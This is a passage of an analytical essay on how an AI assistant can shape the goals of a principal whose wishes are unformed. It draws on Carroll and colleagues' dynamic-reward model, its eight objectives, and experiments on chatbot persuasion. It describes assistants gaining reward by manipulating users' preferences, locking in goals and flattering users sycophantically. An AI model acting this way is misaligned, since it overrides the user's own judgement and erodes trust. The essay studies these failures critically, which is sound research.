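Mara's fund is about ten thousand times the largest prize in Larsson's survey. Someone who wins a million dollars can pay off a house but may still need a salary and cannot pay for a national health programme, so most of the limits that shaped her goals remain. She also has to find her own builders and fill in her own forms, while Mara has an assistant to do that.

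The pattern in the Swedish results must stop holding well before a prize reaches ten billion dollars. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 percent of the prize, and at that rate Mara's would fall by $110 million a year, far more than she has ever earned. Her life may also change more than theirs did. In an older survey that Larsson describes, Kaplan (1987) found few radical changes among 576 American winners, but lives changed more when the prizes were larger.

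Like the Swedish winners, Mara may cling to her job and old routines for a while. This could be a sensible way to stay steady, but the assistant should be careful not to assume that she has considered what to do with ten billion dollars and decided to do very little.

### Choices that change the chooser

People who stay close to their old lives have the advantage of knowing roughly what they will get. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices do not allow this, such as having a first child or, more fancifully, becoming a vampire. People can learn what such an experience is like only by having it, and it can also change what they care about.

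Either effect causes trouble for the usual method of making a decision, which multiplies the value v of each possible outcome o by its probability p and adds up the results:

EV = Σ p(o) · v(o)

Imagine that Mara considers moving to the poor rural region for ten years to run the forty clinics herself. She can look up the climate and the rates of disease, but not what it would be like to have a whole region depend on her, so she has no value to put into the formula. Even if she guessed correctly, after five years she might care more about the region and less about weekends with her sister. Present-day Mara might rate the move badly, while the later Mara might be glad she went. If she stayed at home instead, the later Mara might be equally glad she stayed. Paul sees no obvious reason to let one of these selves decide for the others.

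The main reply is that not knowing how good an outcome would be is ordinary uncertainty, which other people's experience can reduce. Suppose reports from people who made similar moves suggest a 60 percent chance that Mara would rate her new life at 80 and a 40 percent chance that she would rate it at 20. The expected value is 56. If staying at home is worth 50, she should go, even if she has no idea what the new life would feel like.

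Paul answers that averages over other people may say little about any one person. She also thinks that someone who sets aside her own view of her future and follows the statistics has given up part of what makes the choice hers. Her own proposal is that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life, with its new preferences, would be like. (Others argue that a person can rationally work towards values she does not yet have.)

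The reply deals well with the first problem but less well with the second. The 80 is a later Mara's rating and the 50 is the rating of a Mara who stayed at home, so comparing them requires a common scale for people who care about different things. The reply also depends on having enough similar people to ask. Millions of parents can describe having a child, but hardly anyone has received ten billion dollars overnight. Mara could learn more by looking for evidence on each part of the decision. Plenty of hospital administrators have gone to work abroad, and she could spend three months at one of the clinics before committing, though even that might change what she wants.

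### Ants and their humans

Mara can at least picture life at the clinics. A very capable assistant might have options she has never thought of, and some she could not understand if it described them. No human can give an example of an option beyond human understanding, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, uses an analogy. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as the ants understand it. Seven short memoirs by these humans describe different ways the arrangement could work.

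In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants begin to die in large numbers, they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and drop them beside the ants to have anteaters to kill. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm.

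Stricter rules prevent such schemes but also limit how much the humans can help the ants. In the third memoir, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time but still do only their old jobs, so the colonies collapse even though the humans have identified the deadly fungus. In the fourth, they may only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. In the fifth, they may act on their knowledge as long as the ants would recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the nest, but they can't use an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond what ants understand, and many colonies die.

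In the sixth memoir, the humans can change anything except the ant hill. They guard against new diseases, fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety, and plan to move the Earth out of danger as the sun changes. The ants never learn that other planets exist, though they might have liked to live on one, even if their hill there were slightly different.

Finally, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It concludes that some ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would slow down for them and they could watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus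 their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants. Working out what a person would want after ideal reflection risks the same difficulty, at least where the reflection would have to change her a great deal.

Conitzer means the analogy for AI that is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He suspects that many researchers have a more modest system in mind, such as one whose ideas a person could follow with enough effort and help. Mara's situation is mostly closer to this modest case. She has probably never thought of promising to buy large amounts of a vaccine before it exists, to give companies a reason to develop it, but the idea takes one sentence to explain. An assistant that, like the humans in the fifth memoir, kept to projects she already recognised would build her a hospital and never mention the vaccine idea.

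### Values outside familiar conditions

Mara might fully understand an option and still judge it badly. Some AI safety researchers compare human values with machine learning systems, which often fail when conditions differ from those in training. A program that learned to recognise streets from daytime photographs may fail at night, a problem known as distributional shift. People can also search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a program fail. A typical one is a photograph changed too slightly for a person to see, but enough to make the program confident of the wrong label.

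On this view, people's values make sense only in a small region of all possible situations. Outside it, their judgements become more or less random, and it would be a mistake to treat them as what people really want. Even a well-meaning AI system could take people out of this region, for example by giving them so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. Trying hard to please them could make things worse. If Mara's assistant searched a million possible projects for the one she would like most, it might find one that appeals to her because of a quirk in her judgement.

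Other researchers in the same debate think the comparison is weaker than it looks. They accept that quick intuitions may fail badly in strange conditions, but point out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in. Mara may feel much the same about a disease that kills 40,000 people a year as about one that kills 60,000, but she can work out that the second is worse. She can also notice that a problem is beyond her ability and slow down, which an image classifier does not ordinarily do.

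Defenders of the comparison answer that reasoning can go wrong for a long time before it reaches a sound conclusion, and that perhaps only some people would get there. Reasoning may also have its own adversarial examples, which are extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but both may err in the same direction when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true.

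A more basic objection is that a person's values cannot be wrong by their own standard. If Mara ranked two utterly alien futures, nothing in her values would show that the ranking was mistaken, and more likely she would be indifferent. Defenders of the comparison reply that some values are less arbitrary than others, such as those with a deep justification or those learned in familiar situations. They also allow that people may be unable to picture a strange enough situation, and so cannot evaluate it. Mara would then have no judgement rather than a random one, much as she might have no formed goal.

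Reasoning helps Mara most when a standard she already holds applies on a larger scale, as when she compares two programmes by the lives they would save. It helps less when she decides how to divide the fund among saving lives, music, wilderness and people not yet born, because she has never needed a standard for that.

### More of the same

Some people expect much less upheaval. They forecast that AI systems that do what people want will have roughly the effect of a very large pay rise, and that people will spend it on the kinds of things they already buy. People today are many times richer than their ancestors a few centuries ago, yet they still spend mostly on themselves, their families and their friends. The median American household put about 3 percent of its spending into gifts and charity in 2019, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

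Critics of the forecast expect people who become rich enough to run out of things to want for themselves and turn to larger aims. Its supporters reply that there is little sign of this so far, since it is not obvious that people give away a larger share of their income than their poorer ancestors did. The windfall studies support the forecast, at least for sums up to about a million dollars. Recipients in Illinois and Texas spent their money mainly on food, rent and transport, and the Swedish winners redecorated and went on holiday.

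Familiar spending, however, would use only a small part of ten billion dollars. To spend it all in fifty years, even if it earned no interest, Mara would have to spend about $548,000 a day. If she spent $20 million a year on herself, her family and her friends, she would still have nine billion left after fifty years. So even if the forecast is right about everything she buys, nine-tenths of the fund could have no purpose. She could give the rest to her sister, who would then have to decide what to do with it, or she could ask the assistant for ideas.

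## Why an assistant built to satisfy its principal tends to shape what the principal wants

Suppose Mara asks the assistant for ideas, and its designers trained it to make her as satisfied as possible over the coming years. It could find out what she wants and do it, or it could encourage whichever wants are easiest to satisfy. She has few firm wishes about the fund, so a little encouragement might be enough. Mara would be satisfied either way, so a training method that measures only her satisfaction would score both approaches the same.

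In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out when an assistant does better by changing what a person wants. In their opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her to eat vegetables. Alice then eats badly and feels fine about it, though she would have been horrified by this when she made the request.

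### A model in which goals can change

Engineers usually describe an assistant's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function R. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

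M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as where Mara's money is and which buildings exist.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions the assistant can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the assistant takes action a. It describes the assistant's effect on the person as well as on the world.
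- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person would give, when in cognitive state θ, to an action a that takes the world from s to s′. There is one such function for every θ in Θ.

In an assistance game θ is hidden but fixed, whereas in a DR-MDP the assistant's actions can change it. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the assistant knows every R_θ and exactly how θ responds to each action, so the problems they find would remain even if an assistant understood its principal perfectly.

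Each reward function can score any step, including those where the person will be in a different cognitive state. For example, Mara can say today that she would hate to be talked into collecting yachts, no matter how much she might enjoy them later.

In the model, a person's reward function is whatever the best available learning method would produce if applied to her now. The result would reflect her tiredness, mistakes and false beliefs as well as her preferences. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to count a change of belief as a change of reward function, but doubt that anyone can reliably separate the two.

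A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all H steps. The DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach:

there is no π such that, for all θ ∈ Θ, π maximises E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

In that case, designers have to decide whose evaluation counts before they can call any behaviour best. They would still face this decision if they treated θ as part of the state and wrote one reward function that depends on it, because they would have to choose which θ to use to evaluate each step. The most obvious choice, the person's θ at that moment, has its own problems.

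### Bob's two opinions

Bob's assistant can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. One step of exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and one step without it turns him back. He gives these scores to each action:

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob currently wants the assistant never to show him such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want the assistant always to show it to him. No policy is optimal under both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

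Suppose the designers let Bob score each step according to how he feels at the time. Carroll and colleagues call the total *real-time reward*. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob has not changed yet, and every later one scores 100. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H. After two steps, the totals are 0 and 20. After three, they are 100 and 30, so an assistant that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

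To say that the assistant influenced Bob, one needs to know how he would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the assistant always does nothing ("noop" is short for "no operation"). The inaction baseline is the probability of each possible path of cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁ and so on, under that policy. A policy π influences the person if it makes these probabilities different:

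P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. Real-time reward creates one in Bob's case at any horizon above two. The assistant doesn't have to intend the influence, so an objective that rewarded random behaviour would also create an incentive if random behaviour happened to change people. Under some earlier definitions, this change would have counted as a side effect.

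A defender of real-time reward might accept the result because, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more as a conspiracy theorist than he lost by becoming one. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes people's scores at different times are on the same scale and that adding them up measures how well a life goes. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The defender might also say that if Bob dreaded the change, he would have given it a score far below −100. But then the later Bob could raise his own scores, and the two could keep making their scores more extreme forever.

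Maximizing real-time reward can even lead an assistant to do something the person opposes in every cognitive state. In another of their examples, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After the assistant influences her, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She always prefers inaction, yet over ten steps inaction earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because influence keeps her in a state where she scores both options higher.

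Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a story about Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 while she is tired, but at 100 once she has energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would want Bob's assistant to leave him alone. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no general formula applied to the model can give both answers. A designer would need to know more, such as whether the person's preferences changed in an acceptable way.

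### Holding people to their first goals

An obvious remedy is to learn what someone wants at the start and ignore any later change. The assistant then maximises *initial reward*, which scores every step by θ₀, the person's initial cognitive state. It would seem to have no reason to change the person's goals, since it would gain nothing by doing so.

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows why serving a principal's initial goals can fail. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it does not make him happy. He has never pursued it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. Judged by his initial ambition, the best policy is to get him writing and keep him at it. He would then score each step at −10, so a hundred steps would total −1,000 by his own evaluation at the time. However low that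 score was, the best policy under this objective would stay the same. The assistant gains nothing from changing Derek's goals, but it changes them because he can only achieve his initial ambition by living in a way that makes him lose it.

Optimizing for initial reward can also stop people from changing when they otherwise would, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward function. The assistant will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will draw him back in. Retraining it every few months may not help, because each time Bob will ask for more of the same. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient was about to question.

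An assistant can lock in a goal without saying anything. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot make soup. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Their preference, θ, runs from 0, if they enjoy only delivering plates, to 1, if they enjoy only delivering onions. Each onion they deliver moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0.

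Suppose the person starts at θ = 0. A robot that maximises real-time reward does better by blocking their way to the plates until they give up and carry onions, because someone who enjoys onions gets three enjoyable deliveries per soup instead of one. A robot that maximises initial reward does better by never letting them deliver an onion, even when it would help the team, because a single onion would move θ to one half and they might then want to divide the work differently.

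Mara's assistant could block or open paths in much the same way. It might arrange meetings with hospital architects within a day and take a month to find anyone who works on wilderness. She would learn more about hospitals and might come to care more about them, even if the assistant never recommended one.

### Long and short horizons

Bob's assistant begins to gain from influence at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a broad class of cases. Their theorem covers finite DR-MDPs without chance events in which the person has two possible cognitive states, the assistant can move her from one to the other with a particular action, and she cannot go back. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. If, for some ε > 0,

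r̄(after influence) − r̄(best policy without influence) > ε

then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof relies on the initial loss from influence being limited while the later gains keep adding up. With Bob's numbers, the assistant falls 110 points behind on the first step and then gains 90 points on every step after that, so it is 20 behind after two steps and 70 ahead after three. Bob can go back to his old self, so the theorem does not strictly cover him, but the arithmetic works the same way. Influence would eventually have come out ahead even if the first step had lost a million points. The theorem applies equally to good influence, such as a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love mathematics. It shows that an assistant with a long enough horizon will change the person whenever the changed person gives higher average scores,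 whether or not the change is good for her.

Shortening the assistant's planning horizon prevents only some of this influence. It rules out influence that takes many steps and removes the reward for influence whose benefits come late. But it doesn't prevent influence that brings immediate benefits, and it hides any later harm. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks than honest news today but leaves readers disillusioned and less interested tomorrow. A recommender system that plans one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will mostly avoid it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

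Lengthening the horizon to prevent clickbait could give the assistant an incentive to get people addicted, which takes longer. There may be no length that avoids both. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, the assistant cannot influence the person with a horizon of one step. With two to five steps it can, but doing so lowers its total score. Influence raises the total at horizons from 6 to 15 steps but no longer does at 16, because the changed person's scores keep falling. A designer who tested the system at five steps and at twenty would find no incentive to influence the person and might wrongly conclude that every length in between was safe.

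Designers may also be wrong about how far ahead their system effectively plans. A video site might recommend whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest session. The system appears to plan only one step ahead, but if the company keeps retraining it on the results of its own recommendations, it can learn to choose as though it had planned the whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified system with good enough predictions. The result may not hold exactly for real sites, whose users and content keep changing.

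The usual way of training chatbots also rewards immediate results, because people compare single replies or short conversations. *Position* (2026) argues that this favours replies that feel supportive at the time, often because they agree with the user, over replies that would help more in the long run. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when preference data push a model towards uncritical agreement. If Mara sounded excited about the hospital, a chatbot trained this way could strengthen her excitement with each pleasant reply, without any plan to do so.

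### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose when a person's goals can change. In the table, R(t; θ) means R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that the person would give to step t if she were in cognitive state θ. Her cognitive state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t, and θ_H at the end. Each Σ sums over the steps, and the assistant maximises the expected total.

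| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | The person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. | The assistant can gain by making her easier to please. |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight. | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence can pay even in a single step. |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | If new goals earn nothing, the assistant should have no reason to cause them. | Old goals become locked in, and the assistant may still change the person, as with Derek. |
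| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ, given π_noop) · R(t; θ) | Goals should count as they would have developed without the assistant. | The assistant cannot help her develop better goals than those, and Derek still becomes a poet. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), allowing only policies that leave the inaction baseline unchanged | A ban on influence makes it safe to please her in the moment. | The assistant may be able to do little or nothing. |
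| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the current step only | An assistant that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit it. | Clickbait still pays, and the assistant is less capable. |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θ*) | One cognitive state, θ*, such as a well-informed one, judges best. | Someone has to choose θ*, and pursuing its aims may lead her away from it. |
| ParetoUD | Choose π so that, for every θ, its expected total is at least that of π_noop, and no other such policy is better for some θ and worse for none | No version of the person should be worse off because the assistant exists. | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies. |

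Existing systems resemble several of these. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count each click as a reward when it happens, which is close to real-time reward. A system that learns a person's reward function and then pursues it for a long time is close to initial reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward if each word of a chatbot's reply counts as a step, because the person judges the reply after reading all of it. If the whole reply counts as one step, the method resembles myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues offer these as rough comparisons, since real training data mix the judgements of many people in many cognitive states.

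Final reward gives the oddest result for Derek, because the best policy keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop. Once he is no longer a poet, his old ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on years that he hated. His endorsement would be genuine, but the designers would have obtained it by choosing when to ask him.

A designer could get sensible behaviour in each case by picking a suitable θ* for it, but would have to know the right answer already. Of the other seven objectives, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone, and both also leave Diana on the couch.

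### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD is the paper's most cautious proposal. The "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total of R_θ when the assistant follows policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ ∈ Θ

In other words, the person must consider the policy at least as good as doing nothing, whichever cognitive state she judges it from. The policy may influence her, provided there is no possible state in which she would prefer inaction. This condition doesn't require comparing scores between states, because in each state she compares the policy only with inaction.

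Doing nothing always satisfies this condition, since it is as good as itself. To avoid choosing inaction needlessly, ParetoUD also requires Pareto efficiency, which rules out a policy if another acceptable policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none.

The example of an indecisive person shows how the two rules work together. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The assistant could encourage either career or do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. Whichever career Taylor takes up, Taylor will then prefer it to the other. Taylor will also think, as Taylor does now, that staying stuck would have been worse than either. ParetoUD therefore rules out doing nothing and allows the assistant to encourage either career, but it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

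Most cases have less agreement. Over three steps, Bob as he is now scores constant influence at −300 and inaction at 30, so he vetoes constant influence. Diana, while tired, vetoes the nudges for the same reason. Adding another θ can rule out more policies but never make an unacceptable one acceptable. If the person could develop in many different directions, inaction may soon be the only acceptable policy left.

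Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD makes alignment trivial because inaction always satisfies it. Inaction does always satisfy unambiguous desirability on its own, but Taylor's case shows that the efficiency rule can exclude it. Kanwal and Tran's broader, stronger criticism is that influence is often natural and sometimes good, so a useful theory must specify how much and what kind an assistant may exert. They add such limits to the model but leave open how to set them.

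### Goals that respond to the assistant

Other recent work supports the view that the assistant's effect on goals is a harder problem than the fact that goals change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant and a human who play the same game for T rounds. The human's preference can differ in every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence it. The paper gives efficient learning methods that earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly with the square root of T and so becomes negligible per round over many rounds. No efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

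Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that there are "fundamental limitations" when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Their proof allows an adversary to choose each new preference to make the assistant fail. Real people do not form goals that way, so the proof does not rule out helping someone whose goals change in response to the help. But it does mean the guarantee for changing goals does not automatically cover goals that the assistant has changed.

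Lock-in can also involve many people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of people and an AI system that learn from one another's stated beliefs. If a belief passes from the people to the system and back, everyone may count the same evidence twice. With 101 participants, the model predicts permanent confidence in a false belief even when the people and the system discount each other's statements almost tenfold. Other forces can pull a group away from such a belief, and the model does not show whether they would be strong enough. The model covers beliefs about facts, but those beliefs affect people's goals. If Mara's family and advisers all consulted the same assistant about hospitals, their agreement might come largely from the assistant.

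*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the same concern to whole societies. It points out that designers can assume values are fixed either by training a system on one set of values or by having it adapt to what each user currently seems to want. So even an assistant carefully personalised for Mara could treat her hesitant first remarks as her permanent goals.

### If most of the scores are missing

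Carroll and colleagues assume that the person can score every action in every cognitive state. Mara cannot score most of the things she could do with the fund, so applying the eight objectives to her extends their model. The conclusions below are argued from that extension, and nobody has proved or tested them.

Suppose the designers ask Mara to score a long list of possible steps. She gives 10 to a weekend with her sister and −5 to a night shift, and leaves nearly everything else blank. The program can't calculate with blanks, so the designers might replace each one with 0, although a blank does not mean she is indifferent.

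With the blanks set to 0, initial reward would depend almost entirely on Mara's sister and the night shifts. The assistant might spend part of the fund on getting the sister every weekend free instead of every other one, perhaps by paying her employer to hire someone else for those days. Every use of the remaining billions would earn the same reward, so the assistant would have to choose on some other basis, such as which project its training had made most familiar. Its own habits would then determine how nearly all the money was spent, even though the objective was meant to hold it to Mara's goals.

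Under real-time reward, an assistant would have less reason to avoid influencing Mara than Bob. The only penalty for influencing Bob was his −100. Mara does not object to goals she has never considered, so in her case the −100 becomes 0 and the other numbers stay the same. After two steps, influence has earned 100 and doing nothing has earned 20, so influence has the higher total one step sooner than it did with Bob. The influence would also be harder to notice, because Mara would have no earlier goal to compare with the new one.

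Under final reward, the assistant could choose which future Mara would rate the outcome. Suppose it could lead her to care deeply about any one of three projects: a hospital, rural clinics or a private art collection. She would rate the hospital at 60, because planning disputes would delay it for years, and the clinics at 50, because staff would be hard to find. She would rate the art collection at 95, because dealers could deliver it within months. The assistant would therefore earn the most reward by turning her into an art collector. Her thanks would be sincere, but they would not show that she had any reason to choose art over health care.

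*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines people whose moral judgements shift between sessions, suggests that when preferences are "not well-formed yet", designers could keep presenting new scenarios and align the system with the preferences that eventually form. This would be better for Mara than relying on her first answers. But the scenarios would help to form her preferences, just as a first price did in the headphone experiments. If the assistant chose the scenarios and were then rewarded for satisfying the resulting preferences, it could still gain by choosing scenarios that led her to easy goals.

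A myopic assistant with no such plan would just try to make each reply as welcome as possible. When Mara said "a hospital, I suppose", an attractive drawing of one would probably please her more than a question about what she meant. The next reply would start from her interest in the drawing, and after twenty replies she might have a firm goal that neither she nor the assistant had intended.

### What would have happened without the assistant?

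Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both depend on how Mara's goals would have developed if the assistant had done nothing. At least three versions of "nothing" seem reasonable:

- **No fund and no assistant.** Mara would have kept her old goals, and a baseline based on them would say almost nothing about ten billion dollars.
- **The fund without the assistant.** She would have hired lawyers, bankers and perhaps the director of a foundation. They would have influenced her too, in directions that depended on whom she happened to meet first.
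- **The fund and a silent assistant.** She would know that she could ask for almost any lawful project, which might affect her hopes even if she never asked. Her first ideas would come from newspapers, friends and her own past.

The choice of comparison matters. If the assistant mentions the idea of promising to buy a vaccine before it exists, it departs from the version in which she has neither fund nor assistant, but it may not depart from the one in which a foundation director would have told her the same thing a week later. Many of her options exist only because the assistant can carry them out, so removing the assistant to see what she would have wanted would also remove many of the things she could want.

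Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define and recommend more caution about influence when it is. A recommender system has to show something, so their clickbait example counts showing ordinary news as inaction, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Kanwal and Tran let the designer choose a reference policy for each setting, such as comparing a teaching program with a human tutor. They also warn that using inaction as the baseline can preserve harm, as when someone would have stayed addicted without intervention. For Mara, a designer could use a conscientious human adviser as the reference, which is at least easier to imagine than an assistant that does nothing. But advisers differ, and choosing one involves a view about what sort of influence she should receive.

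Under constrained real-time reward, the assistant could not change the probability of any later cognitive state from a baseline chosen by the designers. Almost any informative answer would change those probabilities for a principal whose goals are still forming, so if the baseline were silence, the assistant could not tell her what a hospital costs.

Privileged reward would need a particular θ* to judge by, such as the preferences Mara would have after ten years of careful thought. But those preferences might differ depending on whom she talked to and what she tried during those years. Picking one set would decide for her what she wants before she has worked it out herself.

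ParetoUD would require every Mara she could become to agree. One loves wilderness and would object to new buildings, another would resent every dollar that did not go to vaccines, and another would give the whole fund back. Taylor's possible selves all agreed that being stuck was the worst outcome, but Mara's might not, because keeping the money safe for a year might suit many of them better than spending it on somebody else's project.

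The test EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) also has no answer when Mara cannot compare a policy with doing nothing. Under a strict reading, a policy fails unless she ranks it at least as high, so present-day Mara would veto nearly every project because she had no view on it. Under a lenient reading, a policy passes unless she ranks it lower, and she would veto almost nothing. Most objections would then have to come from her possible later selves, and the assistant would have to predict what they were like. A few actions, such as protecting the fund from thieves, would probably pass on either reading. Asking her what she cares about might not, since asking could change her answer.

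## Evidence that AI systems already affect what people want and choose

Conversations with chatbots can change people's beliefs, choices and goals, and most experiments measure only one of these. If Mara's assistant convinced her that malaria kills more people than she had thought, it would change a belief. If she then gave money to a malaria programme, it would also have affected a choice. It would have changed a goal only if she came to care more about something than she had before. Two other things matter in her case: how long such effects last, and whether the people in the experiments started with settled views, because she has few settled views about the fund.

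### Political opinions

The largest experiments deal with political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 11.8 points, measured against a group that had no such conversation. An older version of about the same size moved them 8.6 points. The difference apparently came from how OpenAI trained the two versions after the initial stage.

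The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When the instructions emphasised facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instructions only asked the model to be persuasive. Giving the model details about the person added 0.4 points on average. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Everyone had stated an opinion before the conversation, but the experiments covered 707 issues, and some people had probably given their opinions little thought. Mara's assistant would have no instruction to persuade her, but if it told her far more about hospitals than about rural clinics, the imbalance could sway her more than an appeal tailored to her personality.

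People may resist an argument that conflicts with their values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots presented the same accurate facts about defence spending in terms of either pacifism or economic conservatism. People whose values matched the framing moved towards the chatbot's position, while those whose values conflicted with it tended to move away. The study is exploratory and covers a single issue. If the result holds for other issues, Mara would resist a proposal that offended her sense of fairness, but she might barely resist a case for spending the money on wilderness instead of music.

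### Moral judgements and values

Moral judgements are closer to goals than policy opinions are. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a 9-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. Each person discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics.

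When people judged an act mildly, the first chatbot argued for a stricter view, and the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. When they judged it harshly, the chatbot argued for leniency, and the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes lasted, with averages of 4.7 and 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed for the acts that people discussed with the neutral chatbot. People found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the difference. There was no consistent effect on how severely they wanted to punish the acts.

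The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. But the comparison for stricter judgements included only 26 people, so the size of that change is uncertain.

A chatbot can also affect people's values when it isn't arguing for anything. In an experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults read about real people's dilemmas, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. During the second of three rounds, most participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The rest read fixed considerations that the same models had written. The chatbots' instructions named no values and prohibited recommending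 a decision.

After talking with the chatbot, people gave personal values more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from values such as achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without a chatbot. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their values had shifted, so asking Mara whether she trusted her assistant would be a poor way to tell whether it had influenced her.

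The questionnaire covers broad priorities that guide many decisions, so this experiment comes closer to measuring goals than the political experiments do. People's broad values are fairly stable, which may be why the effect faded. But a temporary shift can have permanent results if someone makes a large decision during it. Mara could promise $500 million to a museum that would carry her name, and find the next morning that she cared less about having her name on it.

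### Following personal advice

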